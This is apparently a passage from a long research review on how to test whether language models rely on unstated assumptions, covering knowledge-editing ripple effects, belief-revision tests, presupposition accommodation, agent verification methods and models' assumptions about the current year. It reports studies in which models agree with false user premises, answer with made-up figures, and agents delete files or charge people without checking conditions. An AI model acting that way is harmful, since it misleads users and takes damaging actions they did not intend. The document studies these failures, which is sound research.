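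Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, ran an early test of this kind on a small model that judged claims true or false. For each of 10,444 claims, they retrained the model to reverse its judgement and recorded which other judgements changed. On average, a reversal changed about 180 other judgements, and the most influential 5% of claims each changed more than 390. The researchers could see no reason why one claim affected another, and they describe the connections as essentially random. If changing claim A changed B, and changing B changed C, then changing A changed C only about two-thirds of the time. So 390 changed judgements don't show that 390 beliefs relied on the claim, because retraining may have altered weights that many unrelated judgements shared.

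Larger and newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, retrained four open models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false claims such as "the capital of France is Lyon". They then tested facts that the models had previously got right. These were one to five steps from the false claim in a network of 432,562 facts, where neighbouring facts share a person, place or thing. Across about 139,000 tests, roughly 36% of the right answers became wrong. Very few of these errors can have followed logically from the false claim.

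In all four models, a fact was more likely to go wrong if many other facts in the network pointed to its answer. Changing such a fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was noisy in three of the models. Zhang and colleagues count how many facts point to the same answer, which is different from how many depend on a given fact. Thousands of people were born in London, for example, but almost nothing else has to change if one of them turns out to have been born in Leeds. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Quine's web, in which people give up the best-connected beliefs last. A model may also get some of these facts right by guessing a common answer, and such guesses would be easy to change.

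The pattern of errors also depends on how researchers alter the model. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of *unlearning*, training meant to remove a topic from a model. Accuracy fell most on closely related topics and less on distant ones, and each method had its own pattern. That pattern was nearly the same in four different models, so it seems to reflect the method more than how any model organises its knowledge.

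Counting changed answers is a poor way to measure how much else depends on a claim unless the tester works out beforehand which answers should change. Altering the claim in the prompt avoids damaging the model's weights, but the model may then answer as if the altered claim were true without believing it.

### Which of two conflicting claims a model gives up

In the theory of belief revision, a thinker resolves a conflict between claims by dropping the less entrenched one. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) describes one tradition in which a claim's entrenchment is the amount of information the thinker would lose by retracting it. On that view, central claims should usually survive a conflict with peripheral ones, even when the thinker is less confident in the central claims.

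In rough outline, the software in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) resolves conflicts by collecting statements that a model labels true or false, with a confidence score for each, and adding rules that connect them. A solver then finds the most probable combination of true and false statements. Suppose a model is 60% confident that a shop opens on Sundays and 90% confident that it is always closed on Sundays. If nothing else is relevant, rejecting the first statement and accepting the second has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while accepting the first and rejecting the second has a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the solver rejects the first.

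Now suppose the model is also 80% confident of each of three claims that somebody bought bread there on a Sunday. If the solver rejects Sunday opening, it must also reject all three, and this combination has a weight of 0.4 × 0.2³ × 0.9, or about 0.003. Keeping all four claims and rejecting the claim that the shop is always closed has a weight of 0.6 × 0.8³ × 0.1, or about 0.031. The solver now keeps Sunday opening because three other claims depend on it, even though the model is no more confident of it than before.

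Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested which claim models give up without a solver. They took general facts from a collection of school-level science and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an observation that conflicted with each fact, along with possible explanations. After filtering and editing, they had 1,709 items. One item pairs the fact that young amphibians live in water with the observation of a young amphibian living on land. Each item appeared in three tasks:

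- In *abduction*, the model chose the best explanation of the observation. One option denied the general fact ("Young amphibians do not live in water"). The other mentioned a special condition, such as food or shelter on land.
- In *revision*, the model chose which of two statements was more likely to be revised. One was the general fact, and the other denied that there was any special condition or mistaken observation.
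- In *argument generation*, the model received the fact as a "hypothesis", together with the observation, and wrote a conclusion.

The researchers counted how often each model protected the general fact, by blaming a special condition or the observation instead:

| Model | Abduction | Revision | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
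| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |

Flan-T5-XXL, the largest of four Flan-T5 models, protected general facts in 83.1% of cases when choosing an explanation (abduction) but in only 7.1% when choosing what to revise. Across the four models, larger ones protected facts more often in abduction and less often in revision. Kim and Thorne conclude that models only partly treat general facts as the core of a web of belief.

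### Why the tasks disagree

The high abduction scores are weak evidence that the models were holding any background assumption fixed. "Young amphibians do not live in water" is a bad explanation of why one young amphibian was on land, because it is a sweeping generalization from a single case. A model could reject it and choose the option about food and shelter even if it had no prior confidence in any claim about amphibians.

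The revision task is hard to interpret for a different reason. A model could reasonably take the question "Considering the observation, which option is more likely to be revised?" to mean "Which statement does the observation contradict?", and the observation directly contradicts the general fact. To choose the other option, the model has to notice that revising "there are no unusual predators" would mean there are some, and that they might have driven the animal onto land. Revising a fact also needn't mean giving it up. Someone who changes "young amphibians live in water" to "young amphibians usually live in water" has kept nearly all of it, but the test would count this as a failure to protect the fact.

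Some of the observations are poor counterexamples. One item pairs "a metal is usually a solid at room temperature" with the observation that mercury is liquid. These don't conflict, and suggesting that the mercury might contain impurities is worse than leaving both statements alone. Other observations assert that the fact is false. In one, somebody reports observing that the circulatory system does not transport blood throughout the body. Another item pairs the fact that cardboard is always nonmagnetic with a report that some cardboard is magnetic, so a model that accepts the report has to reject the fact.

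Poor items alone can't explain the gap, because the same observations appeared in both tasks. They could contribute in combination with the wording, since a direct contradiction makes the general fact the obvious answer to the revision question. But some choices are still hard to excuse. Given the observation that the kidney is not in the abdomen, most people would suspect a mistake, but GPT-4 chose to revise the anatomical fact rather than the statement that there was no mistake in the observation.

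Kim and Thorne also gave 100 items to each of ten people, five on each task. All five in the abduction group protected the general fact more than half the time, but only three of the five in the revision group did. The revision group still protected facts more often than the GPT models did. This suggests that the wording accounts for part of the gap but probably not all of it, although five people per task is too few to say how much.

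The argument generation scores also have problems. Calling the fact a "hypothesis" encourages the model to treat it as unproven, and the scoring was loose. One model was told that monkeys give birth to live young and that somebody had seen one laying eggs. It answered "Monkeys can lay eggs", and the researchers counted this as protecting the general fact.

The test also doesn't control for a more basic problem: models may withdraw a general claim after reading almost anything. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open models whether general statements such as "Birds fly" were true. When a model accepted a statement, they added a sentence and asked again. Agreement fell significantly in every model after an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), although people normally still accept "Birds fly" in that case. It also fell significantly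 after a supporting example ("Owls fly") and after an irrelevant sentence about garden hoes. With abstract statements such as "Birds have property P", one model's agreement fell below 10% after a supporting example.

The models in Leidinger and colleagues' experiment may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Kim and Thorne asked each question only once, so repetition can't explain their results. But they didn't include irrelevant or supporting observations for comparison, so the models' low scores don't show how much of the effect came from the counterexample.

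They also retrained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to reject general facts. It learned this about as readily as it learned to reject ordinary facts from Wikipedia. When the training text contained only counterexamples, the model still accepted the general facts after five passes through the text. The researchers don't take this as evidence that general facts are protected from revision, because other work had found that models often fail to draw the consequences of what they learn in training.

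A better conflict test would start with two claims that the model accepts with equal confidence, one of which has many more consequences. The tester could give the model a reliable report that one of the claims must be false, without saying which, and then ask about each claim separately to avoid using the word "revised". Some trials should use an irrelevant report as a control. If the model usually kept the claim with more consequences, that would be fairly good evidence that a claim's centrality makes the model less likely to give it up.

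No one appears to have directly replicated Kim and Thorne's 2024 test on newer models. Sokol and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to theirs, but they applied pressure to single claims and never asked a model to choose between two. The strongest model Kim and Thorne tested was GPT-4, so their results may not hold for the models of 2026.

### Consistency among related facts

A tester can also ask whether a model knows the facts surrounding a claim. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measure this with a score they call *Neighbor-Consistency Belief*. If $f^{*}$ is the fraction of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and $f_i$ is the same fraction for the $i$-th of $m$ related questions, the score is

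$$S=f^{*}\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{m}f_i\Bigr)^{1/m}$$

Suppose a model always answers the target question correctly, and its fractions for four related questions are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The score is $0.648^{1/4}$, or about 0.90. If the fractions are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is $0.04^{1/4}$, or about 0.45. Repeatedly sampling only the target question would give a perfect agreement score in both cases. If the model never answers one of the related questions correctly, the score is 0.

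The researchers built a set of 2,000 target facts with an average of about eight related questions each. A language model wrote the questions from the correct answer to the target. Some ask about an attribute of that answer, others ask about something that must be true if the answer is right, and the rest are multiple-choice questions that distinguish the answer from similar people, places or things. Each question names its subject so that it makes sense on its own. Other models checked the wording and the answers, and then two out of three human experts had to approve each question.

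One target question was where in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began. The model correctly answered Belfast every time, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When a prompt included the claim that "verified records" put Burnham Junction in Waldo County, the model switched its answer to Burnham Junction. Its original answer was easy to change, despite being consistent, because the model was wrong about a related fact.

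Xu and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. They compare a model that has connected knowledge of the subject, which should get all the related questions right, with one that has memorised a single isolated answer and would have to guess. If the model gets eight yes-or-no questions right, the likelihood ratio is $1/0.5^8=256$ in favour of connected knowledge. With only one question, it is 2. The exponent $1/m$ in the formula removes this difference, so the score is 1 in both cases. The score is an average of how well the model answers related questions, and it shouldn't be read as the probability that the model has connected knowledge.

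### Whether the score predicts resistance

In a pilot study, the researchers selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then showed the model responses from several invented AI systems, which all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. So complete agreement between samples is a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer when the context changes.

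The main experiment tested whether the score predicts which answers survive. For each of four models, the researchers took questions that the model had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. They misled the models with invented peers or with documents. Some peers and documents stated false claims, while others gave true but irrelevant facts about the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost:

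| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Documents, low score | Documents, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

High-scoring answers were more resistant to misleading documents in every case, but their accuracy still fell. The advantage also depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When OLMo 2 did so, misleading documents reduced its accuracy by 22.6% on low-scoring questions and 21.9% on high-scoring ones. When Qwen3 did so, its loss on high-scoring questions rose from 14.6% to 33.9%.

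Familiarity may explain much of the advantage. High-scoring facts were also easier and better known. Another model rated how widely known each fact was from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones. A model's training data presumably includes more about well-known facts, which could make the model both better at the related questions and harder to mislead about the target. A random fifth of the related questions was enough to separate the groups, which suggests that the score measures general familiarity with a subject rather than any particular connection. Comparing high- and low-scoring facts that are equally well known would help settle this.

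These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found facts with popular answers easier to disrupt. Zhang's group changed the model's weights, while Xu's changed only the prompt, and the two groups measured popularity differently.

### Training a model to keep its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more resistant, with a method they call *structure-aware training*. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong and first taught it the answers through many paraphrased questions. They then made two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each question alone. The other, the student, saw the same question after a passage of text, which either described related facts or was ordinary text from the web. Training adjusted the student to give the same answer probabilities as the teacher, whatever text came first.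 For a question $x$ and a passage $c$, it minimised the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(y\mid c,x)\bigr)$$

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge.

The student answered 93.0% of the questions correctly without interference and averaged 60.6% under misleading peers and documents, a loss of 32.4 percentage points. With the best of the simpler training methods, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 33.4%, a loss of 52.0 points. The researchers describe the improvement as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, though measured by lost accuracy, the reduction is about 38%. The student had already been through one of the simpler methods before this training began, so it received more training in total, and some of the gain may come from that.

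A larger concern is that the student may have learned to ignore whatever comes before a question. The tests used misleading material, so a student that did this would score well. Nobody checked whether the student would accept a good correction, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method could make false information harder to correct with evidence. This concern is realistic because the training that made Llama more resistant in Ma and colleagues' experiment also made it much less likely to correct its mistakes. The student should be tested on reliable documents that contradict the new facts before anyone calls those facts well-held revisable claims.

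### What the score leaves out

The score measures coherent knowledge around a fact, not how much depends on that fact. Most of the related questions are about the answer, in this case Belfast, rather than about what follows from the target claim. If the railway had started somewhere else, Belfast would still be on the coast in Waldo County. A model's claim about the railway could therefore be robust without being a background assumption. The model could answer detailed questions about Belfast correctly, get a high score and keep its claim despite every misleading document, yet never use the railway's origin to answer anything else.

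The score can also be 0 for a background assumption on which many answers depend. Suppose that in 2026 a model assumes it is 2024. It never gives the right answer to "What year is it?", so $f^{*}$ and the score are both 0. Yet its answers about people's ages, the time since the treaty and the years left until 2030 might all be consistent with 2024. The formula doesn't measure this consistency because it counts correct answers.

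A tester could repair this by counting answers that agree with 2024 instead of correct answers. The model would then score 1, which would show how consistently it relies on the wrong year. Xu and colleagues did not do this because they wanted answers that experts could check once and for all, so they left out facts that change over time and rewrote questions to refer to fixed dates. Even with the modified score, the tester would have to suspect the year, state the assumption and write questions that depend on it.

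## Assumptions a model acts on without checking them

A tester who already suspects that a model relies on an assumption can check by comparing two conversations. The tester asks about the assumption directly in one and sets a task that presupposes it in the other.

A model can rely on an assumption that it rejects when asked about it directly. Suppose a tester asks a model whether Sweden signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The model correctly answers no, with 97% confidence, since Sweden joined the European Union only in 1995. In a new conversation, the tester asks which minister signed the treaty for Sweden, and the model gives a name with 90% confidence. A minister can have signed for Sweden only if Sweden signed, so the model's confidence in any name should be at most 3%. Neither confidence score shows this inconsistency on its own.

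The model's correct answer to the direct question shows that it knew Sweden hadn't signed. If it had wrongly answered that Sweden signed, naming a minister would follow from that mistake. The second question should come in a new conversation, since the model might otherwise avoid the error only because it can see its earlier answer.

### Scoring what a model takes for granted

The question "Which minister signed for Sweden?" contains a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes as given without asserting it. Here, the presupposition is that a minister signed for Sweden. A listener who adjusts their own assumptions to fit a presupposition *accommodates* it. This is often harmless, as when a colleague mentions that her sister is picking her up and listeners accept that she has a sister. Accommodation causes trouble when the presupposition is false. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025),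 in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of someone who asks how old the king of France is, hears "65", and concludes that the other person also believes France has a king.

Accommodation is harder to score than a direct answer. A yes-or-no question has one correct answer, but a response to a loaded question can correct the falsehood, build on it or avoid the subject. Even a "no" can accept the falsehood. For example, answering "No, most never did" to the question "Did voters find out that the party wants to abolish the euro?" accepts that the party wants to abolish it. Lachenmaier and colleagues found their models' responses too long and indirect for automatic scoring, so seven people, including the researchers, classified them by hand.

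The questions concerned the positions of four German parties before the 2024 European election. For each of 147 positions, the researchers asked directly whether the party held it and whether the party held the opposite. They also wrote six loaded questions that presupposed the opposite. Each model answered every question three times:

| Model | Direct questions: correct | Loaded questions: rejected falsehood | Accommodated it | Unclear |
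|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |

Llama did about as well as chance on the direct questions, so it may have failed the loaded ones because it didn't know the facts. GPT-4o's results are more informative because for some positions it got all six direct answers right. On loaded questions about these positions, it rejected the falsehood in all three answers only 52.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one answer accepted the falsehood or left the matter unclear. For positions where Mistral got all six direct answers right, its most common result was to accept the falsehood in all three loaded answers.

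A tendency to agree with the user probably explains some of this. GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of the direct questions whose answer was yes, but only 63.6% of those whose answer was no. A tester who asked only about true positions would have overestimated what the model knew. The researchers also collected answers to loaded questions with true presuppositions but didn't analyse them, so the results don't show how often the models object to true ones.

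### Leaving a falsehood alone and relying on it

The wording of a falsehood can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch mainly on Italian and English text, on false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five ways. The model made 18 errors in 25 when the prompt presupposed the falsehood. It made three errors when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise, three when the prompt attributed it to an invented source, four when the prompt claimed that everybody agreed, and one when the prompt used a leading question. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

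The presupposing version differs from the other four in the subject of its questions as well as in how it asserts the falsehood, which Davide and Collovà describe as the only difference. One of its questions is how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, while the other versions ask for the truth about the false claim itself, which invites a correction. The 18 errors could therefore come from either difference or both. The result still matters in practice, because users who take something for granted don't usually ask about it. But it comes from one fairly small model, and it doesn't show that presupposing a falsehood is what makes it hard for a model to reject.

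The London question also doesn't show whether a model relies on the false claim about France, because the model can give London's population correctly without using that claim. Leaving the claim uncorrected may mislead the user, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on it. A test for reliance needs a question whose answer depends on the presupposition. For example, the tester could mention a trip to London, the capital of France, and ask which currency to take. If the model recommends euros, it has used the false claim. If it recommends pounds, it has left the claim uncorrected but answered as if London were in Britain. The question about the Swedish minister already tests for reliance, because no name could be correct unless Sweden had signed.

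Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether written reasoning helps models handle such queries. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and wrote or reused five prompts for each. These ranged from a neutral question, through a tentative belief, a confident presupposition and a request for an article supporting the claim, to a demand for one with citations. Six models answered with reasoning on, and again with it off or at a minimum. Another model then labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. On a sample of 397 responses, its labels matched the majority view of three people with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

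With reasoning on, the models failed to dispute between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. Reasoning lowered this rate from 31% to 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 45% to 33% for Qwen 3 8B. But it also made Qwen 3 8B less likely to agree with true claims, so part of that model's improvement may have come from being more likely to disagree in general.

The 26 to 42% figures average over all five prompts, including the neutral question, which presupposes nothing, so the researchers are not quite right to describe them as the share of false presuppositions that went unchallenged. For the strongest demand alone, the range was 37 to 70%. Since every claim appeared in all five prompts, the most useful comparison is between the neutral question and the confident presupposition, neither of which requires an essay. Agreement rose as the presupposition became stronger, whether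 the claims were true or false, so the wording affected the responses independently of the models' knowledge.

### Invented facts that complete a calculation

Models seem to flag missing information more readily than made-up information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this with school maths problems. One problem, about a man called Jones, led to a count of 14 items but didn't mention any prices. When the prompt added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model correctly replied that there was no financial information. When the prompt instead added that Jones sold each item for \$3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered \$42 without comment. The original problem supported neither addition, but only the price could be used to finish the calculation.

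Madiraju repeated the comparison on 150 problems with four models. In the table below, the added detail concerned a person already named in the problem. A response can count in both halves, because a model may object and then answer anyway.

| Model | Objected: useless detail | Objected: usable detail | Answered: useless detail | Answered: usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
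| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Objections dropped in every model, though less in the larger models of each family. Madiraju concludes that these models mainly check whether they have enough to proceed, rather than whether the source supports doing so.

The main objection, which Madiraju also raises, is that the model may have been reasoning conditionally. "Given that Jones sells each of them for \$3" sounds like an instruction to suppose that he does, and \$42 is then the right answer. Nobody had told the models to reject information that wasn't in the original problem. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that listeners in a conversation normally accept what a speaker presupposes unless someone objects. If the model was doing the same, the experiment shows when a model checks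 a premise without being asked, but not whether it could check one on request.

Two other results are harder to explain as cooperation. In a version based on encyclopedia passages, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented figure, which conditional reasoning doesn't require. Madiraju also gave Gemma 4 E2B partly worked solutions in which one intermediate number was missing or wrong. When a number near the end was missing, the model still reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% when it was wrong. The model could have checked the wrong number against the problem, but across all positions it pointed out the error in only 34% of cases.

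The pattern reversed when Gemma 4 26B judged whether finished solutions were valid. It objected to 29.3% of those with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. A missing step isn't always a fault, since a reader can often fill it in, but the reversal suggests that a model's tendency to accept invented material depends on the task as well as the material.

### Compliance, cooperation and the cost of checking

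A model that writes an article defending a false claim may not believe the claim or even take it for granted. People write speeches for positions they reject, and a user may want the strongest case for the other side. This objection applies to the two strongest prompts in the experiment by Sathyanathan and colleagues, which both ask for writing. The researchers read 240 responses that supported false claims and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning behind 57% of them. In those cases, the model had at least begun to examine the claim, so the article is poor evidence of a background assumption, though it may still mislead its readers.

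As with capitulation under pressure, a tester can help separate compliance from reliance by giving the model a later task that affects someone outside the conversation. For example, after the model has written an article claiming that a herb cures an infection, the tester can ask it whether a relative with that infection should stop taking antibiotics.

Whether a model should go along with an assumption also depends on who supplies it. Users are entitled to stipulate a price, and a reply that objected to every supposition would be exhausting. A model has less reason to go along with a figure from a search result, a tool or another AI system, since nobody has asked it to suppose anything. A good compromise is to answer "\$42, if the price is \$3, which the problem doesn't mention". This gives the user an answer and states the assumption, so a test should score it separately from a bare "\$42".

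Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that having models check presuppositions before answering can make ordinary answers worse. They compared plain answering with several methods that tell a model to look for false presuppositions, often by listing them and checking each one. The methods that caught more false presuppositions generally rejected more true ones too.

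The checking step was the main weakness. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones.

Even at the better set of rates, the model would make many mistaken corrections, because most questions don't contain a false presupposition. The researchers classified 100 real questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Suppose a thousand questions contain one presupposition each, and 130 of them are false. At those rates, the model would reject about 122 of the false ones and 206 of the 870 true ones, so 63% of its objections would be mistaken.

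To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how common each kind of question is:

$$0.13\,V_{\text{false}}+0.87\,V_{\text{true}}$$

where $V_{\text{false}}$ and $V_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores on questions with false and true presuppositions. Plain answering came out best. As an illustration, a method that scores 2 on the false kind and 5 on the true kind gets 4.61, while one that scores 5 and 3 gets 3.26. The second method would be better only if more than 40% of questions had false presuppositions.

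The ranking partly depends on that 13%, which comes from a sample of 100, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The rate may also be higher in fields such as medicine, where users know less. The formula gives equal weight to a one-point loss on either kind of question, which seems wrong if one mistake is an irritating correction and the other encourages someone to refuse treatment. Still, the results make a strong case against judging a method only by how many false presuppositions it catches.

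Telling a model to be careful can also fail. Madiraju had Gemma 4 E2B decide, before responding to each question, whether to answer it, ask for more information or reject it. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested this one instruction on one small model, so other wordings might work better.

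### Conditions a task leaves unstated

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, often has to rely on unstated assumptions. A user who writes "delete old documents to free up space" doesn't add that the agent should keep files that have no backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files has in effect assumed that losing them wouldn't matter.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 tasks with unstated conditions, set in simulated phone apps. The conditions concerned the user's real goal, irreversible damage, privacy and accessibility. For example, a user might ask for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but still want emergency contacts to get through. The models could discover every condition by exploring the simulation. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all the conditions in 48.3% of tasks.

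That figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they revised many tasks specifically to make a model fail. They also didn't question the agents directly, so the results don't show why an agent failed. An agent might delete a file because it assumed there was a backup, didn't think about backups, or didn't care. A matched test would ask the same agent, in a separate run, whether the file has a backup and whether it should delete a file without one. If it checked, found no backup and answered that it should keep the file, its deletion of the file in the original task would show that it knew how to find the problem but hadn't looked.

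An agent can check an action and still miss a false assumption if it looks only for supporting evidence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, and both are correct. It doesn't look for a message in which one guest cancelled, so it charges somebody who wasn't there.

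Their method, called BlackSwan, tries to refute an action before the agent takes it. It applies only to actions that change something, such as sending a payment, and has three steps:

1. The model writes down what the action should accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, linking each to a part of the code it is about to run. For the dinner bill, one suspicion might be that the list of names includes someone who didn't attend.
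3. It investigates each suspicion using what it has already seen or new actions that only read information.

If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent withholds the action and drafts another. Otherwise it takes the action. The model has to finish its list of suspicions before it gathers any new evidence, so it can't drop an awkward one or raise only those that are easy to dismiss.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. With written reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B completed 58.4% of the tasks when it acted without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing result was 69.8%, for a method that looks for evidence supporting an action. The researchers then varied two features of the method separately, with reasoning off, and measured the percentage of tasks completed:

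| | List written before testing | Concerns formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Looking for conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutations made almost no difference unless the model first wrote down its suspicions, and most of the benefit of writing them down came only when the model also looked for refutations. This fits the dinner example, where an agent that has written "somebody may have cancelled" has a reason to open its messages that it wouldn't particularly have if it were just confirming the invitation list.

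BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for the competing method. The agents completed more tasks despite the risk of excessive objections, a problem that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found. One likely reason is that an agent in AppWorld can resolve a suspicion by opening the relevant app, while a model checking a claim about cancer often has to decide from inconclusive text. The agent can also redraft an action after an unnecessary rejection. The main drawback is the extra computation. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without verification, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

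BlackSwan can test only the suspicions that the model lists. If the model assumes that every guest pays an equal share, it may never list the possibility that one guest ordered separately. BlackSwan is still more likely to expose a hidden assumption than a general request to list assumptions, because the model has to consider each part of a specific action. The method lets an action go ahead if the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion about it.

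### The year the model takes it to be

The current date is an assumption that a great many tasks depend on and few mention. Models tend to place the present near the end of their training data. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. One was to ask for the year, for example by requesting a story about the current year that begins with the year. The other was to see which verb tense the model used. They gave it the words "In 1960 there", then did the same for other years, and compared the probabilities of the next word. The implied current year is the first year $y$ for which

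$$P(\text{was or were}\mid \text{In } y \text{ there})<P(\text{is, are or will}\mid \text{In } y \text{ there})$$

The tense test doesn't mention the current date, so it works somewhat like the loaded half of a matched test. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average.

The year a model states can differ considerably from the year its verb tenses imply. Before its training as an assistant, OLMo 2 7B used tenses that implied 2024, close to the end of its data in December 2023. But when prompts called for the current year, its answers averaged 2016, with a probability of about 6%. After the first stage of assistant training, it answered 2023 to all ten versions of the question, with an average probability of 52.5%. The early gap may be partly due to the prompts, since a story can be set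 in any year. Still, a tester who relied on the stated year would have concluded that the model had little idea of the date before assistant training, although its tenses suggested otherwise.

When the instructions included a date, the stated year matched it 94.6% of the time across 351 target years, but the year implied by verb tense matched it only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with altered dates changed the implied year to the intended one in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly to shift the implied year brought it within six years of the target but hardly changed the stated year.

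These results show that a model can state the right year and still use tenses that fit another, but not that it would get the age of the Maastricht Treaty wrong. The tense measure relies on a single word after a short fragment, and a model may continue that fragment as ordinary text rather than as a claim of its own in the conversation. If all 351 target years are different, most must also be far from the present, and a model told that it is 1790 is presumably playing a role. A more practical test would use only dates from the last few years. It would state the date in the prompt, then ask how old the treaty is and include questions that depend less obviously on the year, such as whether a warranty from 2025 could have expired.

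A model that assumes the wrong year can also reject good evidence. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called raoul describes showing a model a log with a 2026 date. The model seemed to assume it was still about 2024 and treated the date as a bug. This is only one user's report, but a model that assumes it is 2024 in the tax example could similarly dismiss a newer government page as a mistake.

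A model sometimes assumes a period other than the end of its training data. The LessWrong post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December* describes asking GPT-4.1 about the social status of Black people in Alabama "in June", without a year. The model typically answered about a much earlier period, apparently because of the subject. It usually stated that assumption, which at least lets the user correct it.

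Access to a search engine doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to detect when a search is needed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models with search may fail to recognise questions that are only implicitly time-sensitive. "What is the tax threshold?" doesn't mention time, so a model may answer from memory without checking whether the figure has changed. Telling it that the year is 2026 might prompt it to search, and would probably correct a simple subtraction involving the current year. But the date doesn't supply the new thresholds, and a model given the year can still assume that the 2024 tables apply.

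## Reading revisability from internal activations

A model's answers reveal its unstated assumptions only indirectly. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also record its activations and look there for information missing from the answers. They usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations.

### How a truth probe works

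A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it computes thousands of numbers for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and run each one through the model. They save the numbers that one layer computes for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

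$$\hat p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

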